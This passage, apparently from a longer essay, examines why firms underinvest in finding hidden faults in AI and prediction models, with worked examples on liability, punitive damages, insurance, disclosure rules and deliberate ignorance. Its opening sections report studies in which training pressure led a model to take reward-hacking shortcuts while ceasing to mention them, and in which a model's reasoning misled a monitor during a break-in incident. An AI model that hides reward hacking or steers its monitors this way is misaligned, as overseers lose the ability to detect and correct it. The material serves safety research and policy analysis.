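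Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from the company's production models, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning the reward without doing the task properly. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words about these shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

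Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away when it was getting worse. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459 for every 1,000 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That comparison is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although it comes from one small run. The reasoning was still of some use at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

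The likely explanation is that a model can avoid a penalty on what it writes either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If shortcuts still earn a reward, taking them without mentioning them earns more. Training can also affect the reasoning by accident, even when a firm tries to prevent it. Anthropic reports that a technical error let the content of the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

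The same thing could happen to activations. If training penalised a feature that tracks deception, the model might become more honest, or it might represent deception in a way the feature doesn't detect. Anthropic says it never used features as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. When it acted on what features showed, it could instead repair the faulty exercise, which removes the reward for the bad behaviour without rewarding the model for hiding it. This is slower than adding a penalty, but the firm can still trust the features afterwards.

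Persuasive written reasoning can also mislead a checker. Anthropic ran the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident through an automatic monitor that reads both a model's reasoning and its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't described the harm it was doing in its reasoning. A firm could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate whatever either run flags.

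## What a firm gains from finding its own faults, and what society gains

An explainability programme can cost more than it saves the firm (the private return) but less than it saves society as a whole (the social return). Such a programme is worth having, but the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies may invest too little in safety, partly for this reason. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They don't find this assumption plausible, but use it to show how bad the problem could get.

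### A lender's decision

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lender's credit model contains a fault nobody has noticed. The fault would cost outsiders $3.0 million a year, mostly applicants whom the model wrongly refuses or overcharges. It would cost the lender $0.3 million a year in lost business. The lender's ordinary checks have a 10% chance of finding the fault in time to prevent these losses. An explainability programme would raise that to 60%, at a cost of $0.4 million a year. The programme's yearly return is

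chance of a fault × rise in the chance of finding it × loss prevented

The expected saving to society is 0.3 × 0.5 × 3.3, or $0.495 million, so the programme is worth its cost. But a lender that never has to compensate anyone saves only 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or $0.045 million. If there is a 5% chance that it will have to pay for the harm to outsiders, its expected loss from the fault rises from $0.3 million to $0.45 million, and the programme saves it $0.0675 million, still only about a sixth of the cost. The lender would invest only if the chance of paying reached about 79%, or if the chance stayed at 5% and courts multiplied the damages about sixteenfold.

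I have to be careful with invented numbers, so it helps to see which of them matter most.

Whether a lender buys the programme depends on how the losses are split between it and outsiders. Suppose the fault made the model approve bad borrowers instead, costing the lender $3.0 million and outsiders $0.3 million. The programme would then save the lender $0.45 million, and the lender would buy it without outside pressure. A self-interested firm will therefore tend to look for faults that cost it money and may miss those that hurt only its customers.

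The example assumes that the lender retrains its model every year and has to inspect it again each time. If one inspection stayed useful for nine years, the lender's own savings would just about cover its cost.

### What the programme adds to cheaper checks

Suppose instead that cheap output tests already find 50% of such faults, and the explainability programme would raise this to 60%. The programme then adds 10 percentage points instead of 50, so its social return is 0.3 × 0.1 × $3.3 million, or $0.099 million. This is less than its $0.4 million cost, so the programme is a waste of money for society as well as for the lender, although the fault is just as harmful as before.

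This assumes the programme mostly finds the same faults as the tests. If the two methods were independent, they would find 80% of faults between them, and the programme would be worth $0.297 million, still too little to justify its cost. It would have to catch about four in five of the faults the tests miss. For a much bigger lender, where the fault cost everyone together more than about $13.3 million a year, even an extra 10 points would be worth paying for.

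Output testing has the same gap between private and social returns. Raising the chance of finding the fault from 10% to 50% is worth $396,000 to society, but only $36,000 to a lender with no liability. The lender will still run tests that cost less than $36,000, as simple ones often do.

Even if firms spend too little on finding faults, they may not be spending too little on explainability. Showing that they are would also require evidence that explainability finds many faults that cheaper checks miss, and that evidence is mixed. The three best tools in AuditBench were all forms of output testing, but explanations exposed shortcuts in the COVID-19 models that testing at other hospitals couldn't reveal.

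### Why so little of the gain reaches the firm

The basic problem is that much of the harm falls on people outside the firm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who aren't the company's customers and so can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. But employees at technology companies have shown that they care about what their products do. Their concern probably helps a lot when they can see the harm, but it helps much less with undetected harm, because nobody at the firm knows about it.

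The law can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, but people rarely sue over harm they haven't noticed. Making claims easier to prove only partly solves this. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless, but still has to suspect the software. Even so, a single discovery can bring claims from everyone the fault has harmed over many years, so a firm that thinks only about the few customers who complain today may be underestimating its risk.

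A scandal could also cost the lender more than the compensation. If there is a 5% chance that the fault becomes public, and the lender then pays for the harm and loses customers, the lost business would have to be worth about $44 million for the programme to pay for itself. A national bank might lose that much, but a small lender may not have that much business. Reputation therefore gives large, well-known firms a reason to look for hidden faults, though that incentive also depends on somebody finding out about them. Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the link between safety failures and reputation is more complicated than simple models assume.

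Buyers could reward a safer model by paying more for it if they could recognise one. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. Business customers are better able to evaluate what they buy. A bank that buys a credit model, for example, has its own analysts. US lending law also requires the bank to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, so it has grounds to prefer a supplier whose model comes with explanations.

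Customers' demand for explanations is probably the strongest commercial argument for explainability, but it rewards suppliers for providing explanations, whether or not anyone uses them to find faults. A supplier can satisfy many customers by adding a SHAP chart to each decision. A supplier that searched hard for faults and published a list of those it had found and fixed might even look worse than a rival that had never searched.

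Rivals also get some of the benefit. A lender that invented a better way to inspect credit models and published it would help other lenders' customers without earning anything from them. Askell and colleagues mention that late entrants to a market can free-ride on the leader's research. This is a good reason to expect too little research on new methods, but a weaker reason to expect firms not to use existing ones, because most of the spending there is on staff time for the firm's own model, and competitors can't copy much of the result.

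Competition can also make the firm lose more from the programme than society does. If an inspection delays a lender's product by a month and customers go to a rival, the lender loses their business, but the customers still get their loans. Askell and colleagues therefore describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company might accept a delay if it trusted the others to do the same. Their argument holds only if being first is an advantage, and they acknowledge that it may not be, because companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

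### Multiplying the damages

If firms escape most claims, courts could make them pay more for the claims that succeed. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that this is the main economic justification for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

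The arithmetic is simple. If a firm pays with probability q for harm H, and the court multiplies the damages by m, the firm expects to pay

q × m × H

This equals H when m = 1/q. The lender has a 5% chance of paying, so the right multiplier is 20. Its private return from the programme would then equal the social return of $0.495 million. The multiplier of 16 is only enough to make this particular programme profitable for the lender. The lender would still turn down an equally effective programme that cost $0.45 million, although society would gain from it.

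US constitutional law makes multipliers this large hard to impose. The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer's hidden misconduct. State Farm had refused to settle claims against a customer for the $50,000 his policy covered, and had assured him that his assets were safe. He lost at trial, and the judgment was more than three times the policy limit. He and his wife sued State Farm, and the Utah courts eventually awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's highest court relied partly on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that courts would punish it in at most one of every 50,000 cases.

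The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and it objected to punishing a company in one case for what it might have done to other people. That objection conflicts with the purpose of a multiplier, which is to make the firm pay for harm to victims who never sued.

A sixteenfold payment means punitive damages of fifteen times the compensation, above the usual limit. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the lender would pay ten times the harm in total, and the programme would be worth only $0.27 million to it. That would change its decision only if its chance of paying were about 8% rather than 5%. The Court leaves room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect, and undetected harm is an obvious candidate. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, would abolish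 the limit, which he says makes "zero sense" in economic terms. He would also award punitive damages against firms that had a chance of escaping liability even if they had not behaved outrageously, which would include the lender, whose fault was an accident.

A bigger difficulty is that the court has to know q. If the true chance of paying is 2%, the multiplier should be 50, and if it is 10%, the multiplier should be 10. Nobody can estimate q well for harm that usually stays hidden, for the same reason that case reports can't provide a detection rate. Taken literally, the one-in-50,000 chance given in the State Farm testimony would turn $1 million of compensation into a $50 billion award. Publicity also complicates the estimate, because one famous verdict may prompt other victims to sue.

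There is also some evidence that punitive damages don't deter much. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared US states with and without them on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes, and found no significant effect. But real awards don't follow the formula, so the comparison tests punitive damages as courts use them. A predictable multiplier might deter better. It would also increase the damages a firm could owe if it discovered its own fault, which could make some firms prefer not to look.

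### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

A multiplier has no effect on a firm that has run out of money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when an injurer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000 of harm, because the loss is the same to them either way. Society wants the firm to choose the level of care x that minimises

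x + p(x)ℓ

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the harm. A firm with assets y that are smaller than ℓ, and that cares only about its average costs, will instead minimise

x + p(x)y

so it takes too little care. It may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

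Most prediction models can't do damage on that scale in a day, but a hidden fault keeps doing harm. At $3.0 million a year, the lender's fault would do $30 million of harm in a decade, which could be more than a small lender is worth. Large banks and technology companies can pay for the harm from nearly any fault of this kind, so limited assets are mainly a problem with small firms and with faults that affect a huge number of people.

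The legal rule makes a difference here. Suppose the lender has only $2 million available for compensation, but would certainly have to pay if a fault did harm. Under strict liability, it would not buy the programme, because doing so would raise its total expected cost from $0.621 million to $0.676 million, including the programme's price. Yet the programme would cut the chance of a fault that nobody finds from 27% to 12%.

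Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts considered the programme reasonable care, buying it would free the lender from paying any compensation. Its expected cost would fall to $0.436 million, so it would buy the programme. This is an example of Shavell's general result that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care removes their liability instead of just making it less likely.

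A negligence rule also helps when harm is hard to trace. A lender with plenty of money would buy the programme once its chance of having to pay for the harm reached about 44%, compared with 79% under strict liability, though 44% is still far above 5%. The lower threshold also depends on a court treating the lack of an explainability programme as careless, which seems unlikely while few lenders have one.

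Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Firms with few assets have little reason to insure voluntarily. In the example of $30,000 in assets and $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. If the law requires full cover, the firm's premium has to cover the whole expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken them when insurers can't. Requiring a minimum level of assets is simpler, but it can shut out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

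Explainability looks hard for insurers to monitor. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it often can't. An insurer can easily check whether a lender has installed explanation software, but it is harder to check whether an engineer studies the results and has the authority to change the model.

### When one firm builds the model and another uses it

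Many firms now rent or adapt a model that another company built. The builder can inspect the model's internals, while the firm that deploys it often knows more about its customers and what happens to them. Each may leave the search for faults to the other.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The builder first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the deployer can then add more of either. The two firms share the revenue, which grows with both safety and performance. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for one firm or both.

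In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it invests. Some results, looking only at safety, are:

| Rule | Builder invests | Deployer adds | Total safety | Builder's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
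| Builder must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this case, a rule that applies only to the deployer makes the product less safe. The builder knows that the deployer has to reach 0.40 anyway, so it stops investing and saves money. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software for clinical notes on top of another developer's model. If only that company has to meet a standard, the developer may do less and leave the company to make up the difference.

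When the regulator sets strong enough safety minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without a rule, both invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. The rule also makes a promise to invest more believable. Without it, the deployer would profit by breaking the promise, since it moves last.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak rule of this kind that backfires in their model. Negotiating a different split of the revenue doesn't reliably prevent this. But a rule backfires only when the minimum it sets is no higher than the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway, and a rule that applies only to the builder doesn't backfire.

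The model's finding that a weak rule can reduce investment in safety may not apply to undetected harm. The model assumes that safer products earn more, but there may be no such reward if buyers can't see hidden faults. Firms would then invest nothing in finding them, so a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment. The model's more encouraging result wouldn't hold either, because extra safety would bring in no revenue and both firms would lose money by complying. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety, which is doubtful for faults that nobody has found and depends on how well audits work.

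De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the developer of an AI system or the expert who uses it should pay when a false output causes harm. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer buys the system and decides whether to follow its recommendation. The expert can check the output first, at some cost, but checking catches only some fabrications. The developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it has invested.

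For example, suppose a doctor earns $1,000 from a risky treatment that does $4,000 of harm if it is the wrong choice, and the AI is wrong 10% of the times it recommends it. Checking each recommendation costs $100 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, which prevents $320 of expected harm. It also loses the doctor $160 of expected earnings, half of it from treatments that would have been fine. A doctor who has to pay for the harm therefore gains $60 by checking, while one who doesn't, and has no reputation to protect, loses $260 and so won't check.

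Making the expert liable therefore produces the right amount of checking. But the developer then invests nothing in making the technology more accurate, because it doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, though less than would be ideal, and the expert does the wrong amount of checking, usually too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when checking is essential and liability makes the expert do it. The case for making the developer liable gets stronger as the technology improves.

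The experiments with people give another reason to favour developer liability. Checking is worth paying for only if the checker catches enough errors. A biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and showing them explanations recovered only about two. An expert who checks one output at a time would also struggle to notice a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases.

Better explanations for users could lead a developer to make an AI system less accurate than it should be. De Chiara and colleagues find that developers may respond this way when people become better at checking the system, much as the builder cuts back when the deployer has to meet a standard. One compromise would make the developer liable if the expert had checked the output, and the expert liable otherwise. A court would then need to be able to tell whether the expert had really checked.

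A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material generated by its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, since it will pay for any failure. But copyright owners have a strong incentive to look for copies of their work. A similar promise about hidden faults in a credit model would cost the developer very little, because few of the people harmed would make a claim.

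## How liability can make firms avoid learning about harm

A firm that finds a fault in its own system usually saves some money, even if less than it spent on the search. But sometimes a firm does better by choosing not to look, which is deliberate ignorance. A study that finds a fault also creates a record, and anyone who later sues can use it to prove that the system caused the harm. The record may also prove that the firm knew about the fault, which makes punitive damages more likely.

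Merck's experience with the painkiller Vioxx shows how much a finding of harm can cost a company. Merck kept the drug on sale, with updated warnings, until September 2004, when a new study confirmed that it was dangerous to the heart. Merck withdrew it, thousands of people sued, and the company's market value fell sharply. Not knowing about the danger might not have protected Merck for long, though, because outside researchers were also studying the drug.

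### Strict liability and the incentive to learn

Shavell concluded in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability, which makes firms liable for harm they cause even if they took care, gives them the right incentive to find out about risks.

Suppose a company is about to launch software that helps clinics decide which patients to see first. The software has an 8% chance of containing a hidden fault that would do $10 million of harm. A $0.1 million study would show for certain whether the fault exists, and repairing it would cost $0.5 million. The company bears all of these costs, including the harm, so it expects to pay $0.8 million without the study (0.08 × $10 million) and $0.14 million with it ($0.1 million + 0.08 × $0.5 million). The study therefore saves the company $0.66 million, the same amount it saves society.

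The effects of negligence rules are less predictable because they depend on how courts judge care. If courts ask what a reasonable firm would have found out and then done, firms learn the right amount about harm. If courts consider only what the firm actually knew, a firm can lower the standard it is held to by staying ignorant.

Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that the firm will certainly pay for the harm and that research gives a definite answer. Neither is likely with a hidden fault. Suppose the clinic software has already been on sale for some years. If the fault exists, it has done $10 million of harm and will do $10 million more unless the company repairs it. Patients have a 10% chance of proving that the software was to blame, but a study that found the fault would raise this to 60%. If the fault exists, the company can expect these costs, leaving out the price of the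 study:

| What the company does | Repair | Expected compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Finds and repairs the fault, leaving a record that patients' lawyers can get | $0.5 million | $6.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Finds and repairs the fault in secret | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |

If lawyers can get the record, the company is better off refusing the study even if it is free. Looking has an 8% chance of costing the company an extra $4.5 million, which is an average loss of $0.36 million. The study would save society $0.76 million on average. Punitive damages equal to the compensation would raise the company's cost of looking in that 8% case from $6.5 million to $12.5 million. But if the company were certain to pay for all the harm either way, not looking would cost it $20 million in that case and looking $10.5 million,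 so it would look. The company has an incentive to stay ignorant because the patients' chance of winning depends on its own research.

In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee examines secret testing for harm that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered it. Lee finds that under strict liability, a seller may test too much, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public finds out, or too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. In the clinic example, a 10% chance of a leak would cancel the advantage of secret testing over not testing.

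The result also changes if firms can't be assumed to get definite answers. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte find that a firm may learn too much whether or not it is fully liable, and may learn too little if it isn't. An ambiguous finding may be especially unwelcome to a firm, because it gives engineers little help in deciding what to repair, but lawyers can still quote it. Inspecting the internals of language models often produces ambiguous findings. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the same feature seemed to represent both a risky idea and the objection to it.

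Insurance can further weaken the incentive to learn about harm. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models a cautious owner who doesn't know whether an accident would do large or small damage. Finding out is free, and it lowers the average cost of accidents and precautions because the owner can choose the right amount of care. But the price of the owner's insurance then depends on the answer.

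For example, suppose a small clinic pays $40,000 a year for insurance and precautions if it doesn't investigate. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it will pay $20,000 and a 10% chance that it will pay $200,000. Investigating would lower the average cost to $38,000, but a risk-averse owner might still prefer not to know. A large firm could absorb the higher bill, so this problem mostly affects small firms. Insurance also protects the people who could order an investigation at a large firm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors paid out of their own pockets.

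### The parallel with toxic products

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described deliberate ignorance among manufacturers in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). In US courts, someone who blames a chemical for an illness normally has to prove that the chemical caused it. This can take years of research that no single victim could afford, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do it. If the manufacturer doesn't do this research, many victims will have too little evidence to win, so the rule rewards the companies that know least about their products.

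Harm from decision systems differs from harm from chemicals in two ways. People with cancer know they are ill, and their doctors may suspect a cause, but a patient whom faulty software moved to the back of the queue may never learn that anything went wrong. This makes ignorance even safer for the company. But outsiders can test software much more quickly and cheaply than they can study a chemical's long-term effects, if the company gives them access.

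### Lawsuits against AI developers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), who teaches law at Yale, applies the argument to companies that build large AI models. He defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits against these companies, but warns that any kind of liability can discourage them from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer can use its tests to show that it was careful, but the same tests can help a plaintiff prove causation and show what the company knew.

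Makers of cars, chemicals and household products are also tempted to avoid learning about harm, but US regulators can order tests, reports or recalls. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI. He also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in the AI industry, because so much of the expertise on AI risks is inside the companies.

Strict liability could make firms more reluctant to investigate harm, because proof that the product caused the harm would be enough to win the case. In the clinic example, raising the chance of proving causation from 10% to 60% adds $5 million to the expected compensation for past harm under strict liability. It would add only $2.5 million if patients also had to prove negligence and had an even chance of doing so. A negligence rule also gives the company a reason to test, because a jury might consider it careless not to. Strict liability does reduce what a firm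 gains by hiding its carelessness, since the firm has to pay anyway, but Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of carelessness would still increase what juries award.

His own example is a developer that can either let anyone download a model or keep it on servers that record how people use it. Criminals can misuse the downloadable model more easily, but their victims will find it harder to prove which model they used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under both rules, but only negligence penalises it for doing so without a good reason.

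Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability discourages investigation more than the other rule in one respect and less in another. He doesn't measure how much testing lawsuits prevent, and some developers do look for problems with their own systems. Anthropic, for example, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins by its own models and published what it found. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies care about more than money, but thinks it would be unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

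### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, supports strict liability for the most advanced AI because he thinks negligence would let developers escape liability too easily. As Ramakrishnan describes the argument, a plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If a model causes harm in a way that current science can't predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution. Courts may then have no way to question whether the developer should have released the model.

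Under negligence law, even if the developer clearly should have tested more, the victim has to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model produced its output. Strict liability would remove the need to prove either that the developer should have tested more or that testing would have prevented the injury. A developer might find a negligence lawsuit easier to defend because nobody understands its model, but that would help it much less under strict liability.

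Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case of an AI developer arguing in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages. Courts have also relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would have prevented a whole class of deserving victims from winning, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

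Most examples in this debate involve harm that people notice, such as a cyberattack, a theft or a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Strict liability would probably make developers pay for such harm more often, and Shavell's reasoning would mostly hold. But when a fault is hidden, the firm's own research may be the only evidence of it, so Ramakrishnan's warning is more convincing.

### Choosing between building and investigating

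Regulators' fines can also discourage a firm from learning about harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. One of the paper's examples of the conflict between these two uses is OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, failed to deliver them and later disbanded the team.

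The firm moves first and spends a share p of its budget on investigating how harmful its product is. A larger share makes the firm more likely to find out, but less likely to develop the product successfully. Anything it learns becomes public.

A regulator can act only after the product is on sale. Once the harm is known, the regulator can either order the product off the market or let the firm keep selling it and pay a fine, which can't exceed the firm's profit. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can't impose a fine, but it can investigate or try to ban the product without proof. The firm chooses p to maximise

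F(1 − p) × [p × K + (1 − p) × U]

where F(1 − p) is the chance of developing the product successfully, K is the firm's expected profit if its investigation reveals the harm, and U is its expected profit if the harm is still unknown at launch.

Suppose a product would earn $10 million, but fines and possible bans would reduce that to $7 million on average if its harm became known. The regulator's own investigation has a 40% chance of finding the harm, and the regulator allows the product if the harm remains unknown. U, the firm's expected earnings if it doesn't find the harm itself, is then 0.4 × $7 million plus 0.6 × $10 million, or $8.8 million. Finding the harm would lower the firm's expected earnings to $7 million, and investigating would also reduce its chance of a successful launch, so the firm spends nothing on investigating.

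If the expected harm is greater than the product's total value, an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is small enough. U is then only 0.4 × $7 million, or $2.8 million, so the firm has a good reason to investigate. But the regulator now investigates too little, because it cares about consumers and ignores the profit the firm would make if the product turned out to be acceptable. Correcting this requires fines equal to the firm's whole profit, with the money going to consumers. The regulator then investigates the right amount, but K and U both fall to zero, so the firm again gains nothing by investigating.

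Figueroa and colleagues conclude that rules can make the regulator act efficiently or get the right investigative effort from the firm, but not both, unless the firm's ideal effort is zero. Getting the firm to investigate requires limiting fines and the regulator's budget, and letting the regulator ban products without proof, so that the firm investigates to avoid a ban. If a product's expected harm is smaller than its benefit to consumers, the regulator won't ban it without proof, and no combination of these rules makes the firm investigate.

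Such rules may do more damage than they prevent, even when they would work. In one simulation, the product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its budget on investigating. Making it do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so under the best available rules it spends nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, threatening a ban becomes worthwhile and the firm spends 38%, close to the ideal of 43%.

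Competition makes each firm investigate less, because spending on investigation gives its rival a better chance of winning the market, but two competing firms can still investigate more in total than one firm would alone. In another example, a firm with no rival spends 47.5% of its budget on investigating, which gives it a 47.5% chance of learning the harm. When two firms compete and luck plays little part in which one wins, neither investigates. When luck plays a large part, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them learns the harm is 52%. Figueroa and colleagues note that competing firms can even investigate too much in total.

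The result for competition assumes that when either firm discovers harm from its own product, the discovery also reveals the harm from its rival's. That makes sense for two social media platforms that may harm teenagers in the same way. But two credit models can have quite different faults, so inspecting one may reveal nothing about the other.

The model also concerns products that a firm can't easily change, such as asbestos or tobacco. Engineers can often repair a faulty prediction model before launch, which gives the firm another reason to look for faults. The argument therefore applies better to harm built into a product, such as a chatbot that makes some users dependent on it, than to a shortcut that retraining could remove. On the other hand, the model assumes that firms can't hide what they learn, although real firms often can.

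### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The economists Matthews and Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that rules meant to prevent concealment by forcing firms to publish their test results can discourage firms from testing, if testing is voluntary.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers would pay $100 if they knew it was good and $40 if they knew it was bad. If the seller has no duty to disclose, buyers who know that testing is cheap may infer that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, and offer only $40. A seller that tests and publishes the results gets $100 half the time and $40 the other half, an average of $70, so it will test if a test costs less than $30 per product.

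Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish the results of any test they run. If a seller publishes nothing, buyers know it hasn't tested and offer the average value of $70. Testing also brings in $70 on average, but the seller has to pay for the test. The seller therefore stops testing, and nobody learns whether the product is good.

Matthews and Postlewaite's argument depends on buyers who care about the fault and are suspicious when a supplier publishes no tests. A hospital buying diagnostic software might well ask why there are none. But a bank might not pay less for a credit model that wrongly refuses good applicants from a small group, since most of the loss falls on the applicants. The supplier then has little reason to test, whether or not it must disclose the results, so a duty to disclose deters less testing than the argument suggests.

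### Making ignorance less attractive

Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that hadn't done basic safety research would have to prove its product didn't cause the victim's illness. In the clinic example, suppose this raised a company's chance of having to pay from 10% to 60% if it never looked for the fault. If the fault existed, not looking would cost the company $12 million and looking would cost $6.5 million, so it would look. But the rule would have no effect until somebody sued, and some companies would have to pay for harm they hadn't caused.

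Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for AI models that clearly malfunction, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless, or the judge could make the developer prove that it was careful. Victims' lawyers would then have less reason to investigate the company's conduct, and such investigations have helped to start car recalls, but Ramakrishnan doesn't think this drawback outweighs the benefit to victims. A bigger weakness for undetected harm is that faults such as the insurer's wrongful refusals rarely look like malfunctions.

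Lawmakers could also keep a firm's audits of its own systems out of court. US credit law already protects some voluntary tests by lenders, though not analyses of their existing loan records. With full protection, the clinic company would face the same costs as if it had repaired the fault in secret, with no risk from a leak. The study would save the company $0.5 million if the fault existed, so it would pay up to $40,000 for the study, less than half of the $100,000 price. Protection therefore removes the penalty for learning about the fault but adds little reward for doing so. It also denies evidence to patients the fault has already harmed.

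A legal duty to test would stop firms from openly choosing ignorance, the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified. But the law would have to define an adequate test. Otherwise, a firm could inspect a few hundred heat maps, which Adebayo and colleagues found unreliable for detecting shortcuts that nobody suspects, and honestly report that it had found nothing.

Ramakrishnan considers enforcing such duties through lawsuits. A developer that lost a case would owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or to employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not employing such investigators. These penalties would make it more expensive for a developer not to know about harm, but they would apply only after a victim had noticed the harm and won a case. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

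He therefore wants regulation before release, with government officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate their risks properly. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as AI models acquired more dangerous abilities. He also points out that even the richest developers could cause a disaster far bigger than they could pay for, so they have the same weak incentive to take care as Shavell's injurers with few assets.

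Requiring approval before release would give firms a strong reason to investigate, since they would earn nothing without approval. Figueroa and colleagues find that this can lead firms to spend too much on investigating and develop fewer useful products. Outside experts may also be less independent than they look. Ramakrishnan notes that many evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their cooperation for access to the models. Testing a model against past records also misses some faults, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

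## Models in which the firm chooses how explainable to be

How explainable a firm makes its system has a longer effect than refusing a single study of it, because it makes every later search for faults easier or harder, whoever does the searching. Engineers can use their understanding of a system to find a fault before launch, and a regulator can use the same understanding to prove that the fault was there. Several recent economic models describe what firms do when they know this.

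### A firm that expects an audit

Lambin and Raizonville believe their model in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (2022) is the first to treat explainability as a strategic choice. They published a revised version in the journal Information Economics and Policy as *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025).

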